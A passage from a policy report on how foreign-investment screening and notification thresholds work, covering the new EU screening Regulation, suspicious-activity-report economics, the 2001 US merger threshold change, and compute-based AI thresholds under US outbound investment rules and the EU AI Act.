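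The number of notifications is also a poor measure of how much sensitive investment a country receives. Germany attracted 412 foreign acquisitions in 2024, more than any other member, but Germany, the Netherlands and Lithuania together sent only 38 notifications to the EU mechanism, about 8% of the total. Spain, Austria, Italy and France sent 76%. Differences in the rules must explain much of this gap, because Spain and France each received fewer foreign acquisitions than Germany.

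Comparisons within one country over time are safer, provided its rules and counting method stay the same, which is why the French out-of-scope share is useful. A 50% rise in the EU total is much less informative when new countries are joining and existing ones are rewriting their laws.

### What the new Regulation requires

Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 should make the national systems more alike. It came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *New EU Regulation on the screening of foreign investments* (2026). Gruia Dufaut's *The European Union Strengthens FDI Screening* (2026) lists some requirements that apply earlier, including a common information form and secure data exchange between authorities.

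Every country must require prior authorisation for investments in a shared minimum list of sensitive areas, and may add others. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) names AI among them. The minimum covers only certain AI applications, however, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关*. A list of applications can be an awkward fit for a developer whose model has no single purpose, as the British AI schedule demonstrated, so the wording that each country adopts will matter. (A separate EU law requires developers to notify the Commission of their most powerful AI models, whoever owns them.)

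The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) considers influence over a company as well as ownership. Under its introductory text, an investor may participate effectively in a company's management through contracts, board seats or leverage as a supplier. A foreign cloud provider that buys 10% of an AI developer and also supplies nearly all its computing power could meet that test, although its stake is well below the British threshold. The EU test reflects the real risk better than a fixed percentage does, but it is harder to apply, so some investors will file because they are unsure whether they meet it.

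The Regulation also covers buyers established in the EU but controlled by a foreign investor, which the current mechanism leaves out. It excludes most reorganisations within a corporate group, unless they add a company from a new non-EU country to the ownership chain. The mandatory minimum does not cover new facilities, so a foreign company that builds an AI data centre might not need authorisation, while one that buys an existing data centre does. Countries can close that gap themselves, and 高 reports that Germany and the Netherlands are already tightening their rules on data-centre investment.

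The first national review may last up to 45 calendar days, but that period starts only when the authority considers the filing complete. As in Britain, a busy authority could meet the deadline and still keep investors waiting more than 45 days after they file.

EU countries currently use the EU cooperation mechanism to notify every foreign direct investment they formally screen. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* explains that, under the new rules, filtering criteria will limit EU-level review to potentially sensitive cases. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *New EU regulation on the screening of foreign investments* (2026) adds that the "comply or explain" principle will become stricter, making it harder for a country to depart from the others' views without giving reasons.

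A filter is clearly reasonable when 92% of notifications close within 15 days, but it may miss a risk that is visible only from abroad. In the earlier example, Spanish officials saw nothing unusual about the sensor company. If they decided that the deal did not meet the criteria, German officials might never hear of it. Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026) describes a planned EU-wide database of notified transactions and screening decisions, which could reduce that danger if the other governments have time to search it.

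Closer cooperation may also lead to more defensive filing. Laurent Bougard, a lawyer at Freshfields, said that authorities already inform one another when an investor files, and that the others sometimes ask the investor why it has not filed with them too. According to Arthur Cox, every country will also need the power to call in unreported deals for at least 15 months after completion. An investor that must file in France will therefore have more reason to file in other countries where it is unsure of the rules. Countries must also publish guidance on what their systems cover. This should help, but French experience suggests that guidance alone may not reduce unnecessary filings by much.

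## What bank reports and merger filings show about reporting too much or too little

Two older American reporting systems help fill two gaps in the British, American and European screening figures. Those figures contain no clear case of an authority missing a dangerous deal because it had too many filings, and they don't show how firms behave when a government suddenly exempts a large group of deals from filing. Banks have filed suspicious activity reports since 1996, and financial institutions now send the government nearly five million a year. In 2001, a change in merger law meant that firms no longer had to notify the competition authorities in advance of many smaller takeovers.

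### Two kinds of bank report

American banks send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. They file a currency transaction report, or cash report, whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks wrong. If a customer deposits $9,500 on Monday, $9,800 on Tuesday and $9,600 on Thursday, no single deposit requires a cash report, but the pattern suggests the customer is trying to avoid one.

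The word "suspicious" is deliberately vague so that money launderers cannot learn a fixed rule and work around it, as the economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). The vagueness also leaves banks unsure what to report. A report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, and nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. But failing to report can be very expensive, as when AmSouth Bank paid $50 million. Companies notify regulators of deals defensively for the same reasons.

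### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Takáts wanted to know what happens to the value of reports when fines rise. His model has a bank, a government and a money transfer that may be laundering. Events happen in this order:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for screening the transfer. If it does, it gets a high or low signal. Laundering is more likely after a high signal, but the signal is sometimes wrong.
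2. The bank decides whether to report the transfer, which has a small cost.
3. The government sees whether the bank reported, but not the signal. It then decides how hard to investigate. More effort gives it a better chance of learning the truth, at a rising cost.
4. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The bank knows more than it can fit into a short report, and nobody can later reconstruct exactly what it knew, so the government has to treat every report alike.

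When the bank gets a low signal about a transfer, it weighs the cost of a report against the expected fine, as an unsure firm does before notifying a deal. The chance of a fine is small but never zero, so a large enough fine makes reporting worthwhile. Once the bank reports low-signal transfers as well as high-signal ones, the government can no longer tell from a report which transfers worried the bank.

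In an example with 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and the bank receives a signal that is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the 100 criminal transfers and, by mistake, for 90 of the 900 legal ones. In the model, the government's best level of effort is proportional to the chance that a transfer is laundering. If, for simplicity, the two are equal, a transfer with a 50% chance of being laundering has a 50% chance of a full investigation.

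| Per 1,000 transfers | Bank reports high signals only | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the government investigates a report | 50% | 10% |
| Criminal transfers caught | about 45 | 10 |

The government investigates about 100 transfers in both cases, but when the bank reports everything, 90 of the 100 investigations are of innocent customers and ten are of guilty ones. The government would also catch ten with no reports at all, by investigating one transfer in ten at random.

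Suppose that, in the same example, each report costs the bank $50. A low-signal transfer has a 1.2% chance of being laundering (10 in 820) and, under the rule above, a 1.2% chance of being investigated. If the bank doesn't report the transfer, its chance of a fine is therefore about one in 6,700. The bank will report every transfer only if the fine is above about $336,000.

If the fine is $500,000, the government can cut it to $300,000, and the bank will go back to 180 reports. Or it can keep the fine and charge $50 for each report, which doubles the cost of reporting and raises the tipping point to about $672,000. Takáts suggests returning the fees to the industry as a whole, since they are meant to make a bank think before sending one more report. He also proposes a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record. A fine can also be too low to keep a bank screening. If screening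 costs $10 a transfer and there is no reporting fee, the bank will stop when the fine is below about $17,000.

More accurate information widens the range of fines that keep a bank screening without pushing it to report everything, by lowering the minimum and raising the maximum. Guidance is one way to improve accuracy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed financial institutions for a report on suspicious activity reporting and found that they wanted more updates from FinCEN on priority threats and tips for writing better reports (GAO 2024).

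A less intuitive result is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A more worried government investigates more unreported transfers, so a bank is more likely to be fined even if the fine stays the same. Similarly, if officials search harder for unreported AI deals, firms could have more reason to file defensively even if penalties don't change.

### Report volumes and convictions

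Takáts compared the model with American figures. Total fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports filed annually by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN warned in 2005 that institutions were filing reports whether or not they found a transaction suspicious.

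This fits the model, but the evidence covers only one country over a few years. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001, which would have affected the number of cases regardless of the quality of the reports.

Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, compared the number of reports filed in 28 EU countries, including the United Kingdom, between 2006 and 2014 with money-laundering convictions one to five years later. More reports were followed by more convictions, both across the whole dataset and within individual countries over time. But the link became much weaker, and statistically insignificant, once the researchers accounted for trends shared by all the countries. Reports per person had more than doubled in the typical country, so anything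 else rising across Europe at the time would have appeared to move with them.

The study is good evidence against judging a reporting system by how many reports it collects. It also gives little support to the strong form of the crying wolf theory, which predicts fewer convictions as reports increase. But laundering convictions are a narrow measure of how useful reports are. Jensen and colleagues cite Italian research showing that reports contribute to cases already under way and often lead to proceedings for other crimes.

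Studies of Italian banks both support and challenge the model. Data from dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues suggest that Italian bankers do cry wolf. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so pressure from the authorities can also produce useful information. Other Italian research suggests that some banks substantially under-report their riskiest transactions, so authorities can receive too many reports overall and still miss the most important ones.

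### How often investigators use the reports

Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million cash reports. The best figures on what these reports lead to come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). About 11.7% of the investigations they opened that year began with a report that a bank or other business had filed under these rules.

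Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique for the Cato Institute, compares that result with the total number of reports. The 275 is an estimate, because the IRS had not published its number of investigations for 2025. It counts only IRS investigations that began with suspicious activity reports, and including all report types would raise it to about 308. FinCEN does not publish how many FBI investigations began with a report. Still, 275 investigations from 4.8 million suspicious activity reports is about one for every 17,000.

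Of the IRS investigations that began with a report, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, even though institutions filed more than four times as many cash reports. A suspicious activity report was therefore roughly 40 times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation. Some of the reports probably dated from earlier years, but yearly volumes have changed too little to affect the comparison much. Even if many suspicious activity reports are filed defensively, a bank's judgement adds a great deal of information that a cash threshold does not.

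According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's online portal. That share excludes reports that agencies downloaded and opened in their own systems. In 2023, the only year for which GAO also counted those systems, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports.

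The threshold for reporting cash transactions has been $10,000 since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and a threshold that kept pace would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Much of this over-reporting happens because the government hasn't raised the threshold with inflation, not because banks report out of fear.

### The case for a searchable archive

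Defenders of the system can reply that a report no one reads when it arrives can still be useful, because it stays in a database where a detective may find it years later when its subject becomes a suspect. Agencies searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. In 88.6% of IRS criminal investigations, the main subject already appeared in at least one report when the investigation opened. FinCEN also links reports to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and to 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

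This is a serious objection to the crying wolf model, in which the government relies on reports to choose whom to investigate. A detective who already has a name can ignore millions of reports about other people, so the volume does little harm. Excess reports remain a problem for officials looking for suspects they do not yet know.

Anthony answers that if most reports help only once a case exists, investigators could get a warrant for the bank records instead. That would work when they know which bank to ask. When they don't, they can search an archive of reports to find out, and they can also use it to connect reports that different banks filed in different years. But the usage figures do not measure how much any of this helped. Anthony recounts that a former FinCEN director was delighted to learn that the FBI was using the data, then asked what for and was told that it was a good place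 to find a suspect's verified name and address.

An archive of filings could help investment screening too. A fund that makes five small purchases over six years may look harmless each time, and only the stored filings would show that it now has a stake in most of a country's manufacturers of a component. The archive is less useful against a single dangerous deal, because officials have to recognise it before it closes. If they find the filing three years later, they can investigate the buyer, but the technology may already have left the country.

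### Changes to bank reporting since 2025

American regulators are now trying to reduce reporting, partly by the means Takáts recommended. FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed new rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* that the Federal Reserve would emphasise "systemic" flaws over "isolated" ones. A bank with a sound system would then have less to fear from missing one launderer, and so less reason to report every weak suspicion. This is close to Takáts's fine-free period for banks that report well.

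Penalties for deliberate violations remain high. In August, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, its largest ever on a broker-dealer for breaking these rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). It makes sense to treat honest mistakes leniently and punish deliberate violations severely, provided that banks can tell in advance how their conduct will be classified.

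The Treasury is also considering higher dollar thresholds for both kinds of report, and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). In 2020, GAO estimated that doubling the thresholds would cut cash reports by 65% but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. Raising the dollar threshold is therefore a much better way to reduce automatic reports than reports that depend on a bank's judgement. Investigators told GAO that they feared losing intelligence.

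Another cut to reporting requirements could affect investment screening directly. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their true owners, an exemption it first introduced provisionally in March 2025. A foreign investor can form an American company and buy through it, so the exemption removes a record that could have helped officials identify who was behind an unreported deal.

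FinCEN has kept a lower threshold where it sees a particular risk. Money-transfer businesses in parts of the south-western border region must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. When FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026, it removed Arizona and California altogether. In New Mexico and Texas, where the order had applied to entire counties, it now applies only in certain postal codes. The order expires in March 2027 unless FinCEN renews it again. A narrow, temporary duty lets officials find out whether small transactions matter before requiring everyone to report them.

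### The 2001 rise in the merger threshold

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires American companies to notify the competition authorities before large mergers. Before the Act, rivals sometimes merged in secret, in deals known as "midnight mergers". Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* explains that the companies hoped their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time officials found out.

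Congress amended the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 2000. From 2001 the minimum deal size for a filing rose from $15 million to $50 million, and a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares disappeared, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. The threshold has gone up most years since. By 2021 the vast majority of American deals went through without antitrust review, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021). Officials could still challenge the newly exempt mergers under competition law, but the companies no longer had to notify them first.

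*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used the amendment as a natural experiment. It compared the change in mergers among newly exempt deals with the change among deals that the amendment did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences. A simple count of mergers before and after 2001 would not separate the amendment's effect from other changes in the economy at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mergers between competitors rose from 100 a year to 130 in the exempt group and fell from 100 to 95 in the other. The estimated effect of the exemption would be 35 more mergers a year, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

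Among deals newly exempt from filing, antitrust investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to firms responding to the reduced scrutiny. The old filing duty had apparently deterred deals that never appeared in any statistics because companies never proposed them.

Including some enormous mergers weakens the comparison, because they may have followed different trends from small ones. In the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, Wollmann (2018) tests whether including them changes the results.

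Stapp (2019) makes a more substantial objection in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, which is that counting mergers between competitors does not show that the mergers harmed anyone. Two small rivals may merge because together they can run a better business.

Wollmann's later research on kidney dialysis largely answers this question. Dialysis patients need a clinic nearby, so a cheap purchase can remove the only local competition. The authorities policed reported mergers effectively, but mergers below the filing threshold almost completely escaped enforcement. Those mergers made local markets more concentrated and lowered the quality of care. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced benefits of roughly $2 billion, or 200 times the cost. The ratio would be much lower in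 an industry where small deals are usually harmless.

Share prices provide weaker support. *Stealth mergers and investment outcomes* reports that, after adjusting for overall market movements, the shares of buyers and their competitors gained more in unreported mergers than in reported ones. If a merger only made the buyer more efficient, its rivals should lose customers and value. Their gains could mean that investors expect companies across the industry to raise prices, although investors may instead think the rivals will be the next takeover targets.

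ProMarket's *Antitrust deregulation is undermining innovation* (2023) says that several other countries relaxed their rules as the United States did, and that many of them show similar signs of unreported consolidation.

### What carries over to investment screening

Bank reports are a poor guide to how many deal filings an authority can handle. Institutions file about 28.7 million reports of all kinds a year, and most of the cash reports go unread. British officials receive few enough deal filings to examine every one they accept. A filing also describes the buyer, the target and the rights that change hands, so an official can recognise a harmless reorganisation without knowing whether the parties were worried about it. Extra filings take up officials' time, as the longer British waits for acceptance suggest, but they do not make the other filings less informative the way extra bank reports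 do in Takáts's model.

Delay also discourages casual merger filings, because the parties usually have to wait for clearance before they can close a deal. Filing one more report costs a bank almost nothing, so Takáts proposes charging a fee. For mergers, a small fee like the one proposed in France would add little to the deterrent effect of the delay, and a large one would fall hardest on small companies.

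Takáts's argument for lower fines applies poorly to AI transactions because it assumes that banks are "honest informants" about other people's crimes. The parties to an AI deal report on themselves, and a buyer with something to hide has its own reasons to stay silent. Lower penalties would also reduce that buyer's incentive to report, so clearer rules remain the safer way to reduce defensive notification.

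The merger evidence is more relevant, because merging companies also report their own deals and wait for an answer. Wollmann's results are a strong reason to doubt that a power to investigate can replace a duty to notify. The American competition authorities kept the power to challenge small mergers after 2001 but almost stopped investigating them. British ministers can likewise call in a sale or licence of model weights that nobody has to report, and CFIUS can review most unreported foreign investments in American companies. Both governments look for such deals, though, so an exemption might reduce scrutiny less than it did in merger control.

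An exemption would probably have a different effect in security screening than in merger review. Thousands of companies could profit from buying a rival, while relatively few buyers want to acquire a sensitive technology for hostile purposes. An exemption might therefore lead to only a handful of additional harmful deals, too few to show up in national statistics, though one of them could matter more than a hundred dialysis mergers. A filing rule can also be effective when officials find almost nothing to block, because it deters harmful deals.

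The dialysis results also strengthen the earlier case against exempting cheap licences for model weights, because a clinic's price was a poor indicator of its importance to local patients. Discovering a deal late would be worse with weights than it was with the midnight mergers, because officials can try to separate two merged companies but may be unable to retrieve weights that have been shared.

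The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, has used special orders to learn about deals below a threshold without requiring everyone to file. The orders made large technology companies disclose past acquisitions that they had not had to report. A screening authority with similar powers could ask a few leading AI developers for all their weight licences and large computing contracts from the past year. Officials could then count how many they would have wanted to review beforehand. That count would be a better basis for setting a threshold than the number of filings they already receive.

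## Notification rules that count computing operations

Firms file notifications as a precaution when they cannot tell whether words such as "use" or "modify" apply to them. Two sets of rules now in force partly replace such wording with a measure of the computation used to train an AI model. American investors must check this figure before buying into a Chinese AI developer, and developers must notify the European Commission when a model they offer in the EU exceeds a set threshold. Some respondents asked British ministers for a similar threshold, but ministers did not adopt one.

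### How to estimate training compute

A common estimate needs only two facts about a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the weights. Tokens are the short pieces of text, usually a word or less, that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. It then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

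For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is where such a model stands against the main thresholds:

| Threshold | What it decides | Status, December 2026 | Model at 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Americans must report an investment in a Chinese developer | In force | 63 times over |
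| 10²³ | The EU probably treats the model as general-purpose | Non-binding guidance | 63 times over |
| 10²⁴, mainly biological sequence data | Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer | In force | Over, but only relevant to a biological model |
| 10²⁵ | Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer | In force | Under, at 63% |
| 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission | In force | Under, at 63% |
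| 10²⁶ | The developer would have reported to the US Commerce Department | Proposed in 2024, never adopted | Under, at 6% |

The formula counts only the parameters a model activates for each token, and many large models activate only some of theirs. Training a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time on the same 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who put the full trillion into the formula would get 9 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that American law banned the investment.

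A second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the rated speed and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. At 40% of rated speed, 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors would need about 58 days to train the 70-billion-parameter model. An outsider usually has to guess the share reached in practice. If it were 30%, the same 58 days would mean 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and at 50% they would mean 7.9 × 10²⁴. These differences don't move this model across a threshold, but a similar error in an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could easily put a model on the wrong side of 10²⁵.

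### The American rule on investing in China

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States. A separate programme, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment abroad in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The final rule (U.S. Treasury, 2024) applies to companies in or controlled from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to some companies elsewhere that depend on them for most of their revenue or spending.

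An American who invests in a covered company must report the deal if the company develops an AI system that meets any of these tests:

- the company designed it to be usable for military purposes, government intelligence or mass surveillance;
- the company intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or controlling robots;
- its training took more than 10²³ operations.

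The investment is illegal if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ using mainly biological sequence data. It is also illegal, regardless of how much computing was used, if the system is exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or if the company intends it for such use. A deal that would otherwise only need reporting is also illegal if the company is on one of several government blacklists.

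A rule that combines a compute threshold with intended use covers a small company that tunes a model to find software flaws, which a threshold alone would exempt. An investor in a Chinese company of this kind has to report the investment because the product is for cybersecurity. But investors also have to judge what a company intends, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the threshold was supposed to remove.

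The rule covers buying shares, lending on terms that resemble share ownership, forming joint ventures, setting up a new covered business in China and investing in some foreign funds. It exempts publicly traded securities and passive fund investments of up to $2 million. It does not cover licensing model weights to a Chinese customer when no investment is involved.

### What an investor has to find out

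Developers know their own training compute, but investors, who have the duty to report the deal, have to ask for the figure, so it may be unclear to them.

The rule depends on what the investor knows, including anything a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. According to the U.S. Treasury, officials will consider the questions the investor asked, the contractual assurances it sought and its use of public and commercial databases. Evasive answers count as a warning sign. An investor who learns after closing that the rule covered the deal has 30 days to report it.

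Suppose a Chinese developer has published a model with 70 billion parameters but will not say how much text it used to train it. By the formula, the model passes 10²³ operations after about 240 billion tokens. That is very little text for a model of this size, so the investor can safely assume a duty to report. The model passes 10²⁵ operations at about 24 trillion tokens, so the investor only needs to ask whether the developer used more than that. If the developer refuses to answer, the investor has good reason to abandon the deal.

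Companies that adapt other people's models are harder to classify. One example would be a Shenzhen counterpart of the British firm that tunes an open-weight model to read building surveys. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, far below every threshold, but the product also depends on the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations that went into the original model. The rule treats "substantive modification" as development, and it excludes fine-tuning only when a company does it strictly for its own non-commercial use. An investor in a company that sells the tuned model should therefore probably report, although the regulation's definitions do not explain how to count computing power. Even with a numerical threshold, the classification of such firms remains unsettled, as it does in Britain.

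### A filing with no waiting period

Investors can report up to 30 days after a deal closes. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that there is no case-by-case review of the kind CFIUS conducts. The investor may receive only an acknowledgement. The filings mainly show the government where American money and expertise are going.

Filing causes no delay but also brings no clearance, so an investor who notifies defensively gains only protection against a penalty. The Treasury expected each filing to take 50 to 90 hours of work, and its cost estimates come to between $11,050 and $26,100 per filing. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the deal.

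The penalty for a $10 million investment could be $20 million. If the investor expected to pay all of it, filing would be worthwhile even if the probability that the rule applied were only about 0.1%. This break-even probability is higher for small deals. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 because its subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics business without reporting it. For a $200,000 penalty, the break-even probability is between 5.5% and 13%, and it is higher if the investor thinks officials may never find out.

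### Far fewer filings than the Treasury expected

When it wrote the rule, the Treasury forecast 318 filings a year from 180 investors. It received about 100 in the first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about 57 a year, or 18% of the forecast, and the total includes semiconductor deals as well as AI deals.

The reporting threshold of 10²³ operations was the lowest the Treasury had proposed, according to National Law Review. So a low threshold does not necessarily produce too many filings, at least when the rule covers only Americans investing in one country.

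The reasons for the low total are less clear. The Treasury had looked at investment data from about 2021 to 2023, and Americans may since have lost interest in Chinese technology or stayed away because of the rule itself. Some investors may also have failed to report. Officials say they have been watching for deals that were "potentially prohibited or not notified", but they have not given a number. Mondaq's *Outbound enforcement has started* says officials reportedly contacted the venture capital firm Benchmark about Manus AI, a Beijing-based company in which it had led a $75 million funding round. The office receives about one filing a week, so it also has time to follow up on deals that investors did report. A lawyer interviewed by Foreign Investment Watch said officials have sent questions about such deals.

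The published figures do not separate filings triggered by the compute threshold from those triggered by intended use or by chips, so they cannot show how well the compute threshold works.

### From a threshold to a ban

Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and supercomputing, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. It lets the Treasury exempt very small investments. It also allows, but does not require, the Treasury to publish a database of covered foreign companies, which could remove much of the doubt about who is covered. The Treasury must report to Congress by June 2027 and every year after that, so better data may follow.

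The Act left the technical details to the Treasury, which published its proposal on 22 October 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the proposal would bar Americans from investing in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system". Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, explain that the term is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The proposal would remove the compute and intended-use tests for AI.

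The public can comment until 7 December. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* gives 13 March 2027 as the deadline for the final regulations. The existing thresholds remain binding until new rules take effect.

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad". They also reverse the Treasury's 2024 decision not to cover the whole AI sector, which it rejected because the economic effect would have been much greater. The Treasury also wanted to avoid covering AI meant only for commercial or civilian use. If the final rule is as broad as WilmerHale's reading, an American fund could not buy into a Chinese company that had trained a small model to spot diseased crops.

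A ban on all AI investment would end defensive notification in that sector, because there would be nothing to notify. But investors could still be unsure whether a company "develops" AI, and they could no longer file to be safe. They would have to give up the deal, risk a penalty or ask for an exemption. The government would also lose the information that the filings were meant to provide. A proposed exemption for investments of up to $50,000 would not help these investors, because it covers only the duty to report and not the prohibitions, according to Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026).

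### The European duty to report a model

The duty to notify under the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a deal takes place. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes one other way into this category, which is for the Commission to designate a model below the threshold.

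A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the developer expects it to. The notification must include the estimated computing and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers can know in advance because they allocate computing long before they finish training, according to the Act's introductory text. The duty can therefore arise before the model is finished, while an investment filing can give officials similar warning only if a deal happens at the right time.

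A developer can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk despite the computing used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra obligations apply, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The developer can request a reassessment six months after a formal designation.

These obligations give developers a reason to stay below the threshold. A developer planning to train a 70-billion-parameter model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could reduce the total to 9.5 × 10²⁴ by cutting the training text from about 26 trillion tokens to about 23 trillion, and the model would probably be only slightly worse. Defensive filing is therefore unlikely to be a problem, since developers can calculate their own totals and have little to gain from reporting a model when they don't have to.

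A lower threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, a status that brings documentation duties but no duty to notify. A working paper suggested 10²² operations, and the Commission raised this to 10²³ in its final guidelines of July 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model can meet both conditions and still not be general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a model that exceeds 10²³ but can only transcribe speech well.

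Under the guidelines, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new one. The Commission generally presumes that a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A third of 6.3 × 10²⁴ is 2.1 × 10²⁴, so a company would have to train the 70-billion-parameter model on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. The survey company's billion tokens are far below that. For such firms, this rule is much clearer than British or American law, although the guidelines are not binding and the Commission still assesses cases individually.

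The clarity has a cost, because a billion well-chosen tokens might be enough to give a model a dangerous skill or remove its safeguards.

The duty to notify has applied only since August 2025, so experience with it is limited. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine the developers of these models only from August 2026. There appears to be no public count of notifications. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, but the duty to notify still applies to it.

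### The American reporting rule that never took effect

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed broader reporting. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have covered computing clusters as well as models, to help the government assess capabilities relevant to defence.

Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes a proposed rule under which companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and on clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second over connections of 300 gigabits a second or faster. The reports would have included companies' plans for the next six months, and the Commerce Department would then have sent follow-up questions.

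A cluster of that size is equivalent to about 320,000 A100 processors. At full rated speed it would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, and at 40% of that speed in about 29 days. Officials would have known about a cluster before its owner used it to train a large model. The cluster test would also have covered a company that rented out its computing power and trained no models itself.

The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reporting rule depended on President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule. Nobody can therefore know how many companies would have reported or whether their reports would have been useful. Quarterly reports still have an advantage over deal-by-deal filing because they show a developer's position even when there is no transaction. The rule would have been less useful against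 a developer that spread a training run over several smaller sites.

### How a fixed number catches more models

Developers keep buying more and faster chips, so an exceptionally large training run becomes ordinary within a few years. If a company's largest run uses 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations and that number doubles every year, its largest run will use 10²⁵ operations after three years, even if several competitors are still far ahead of it.

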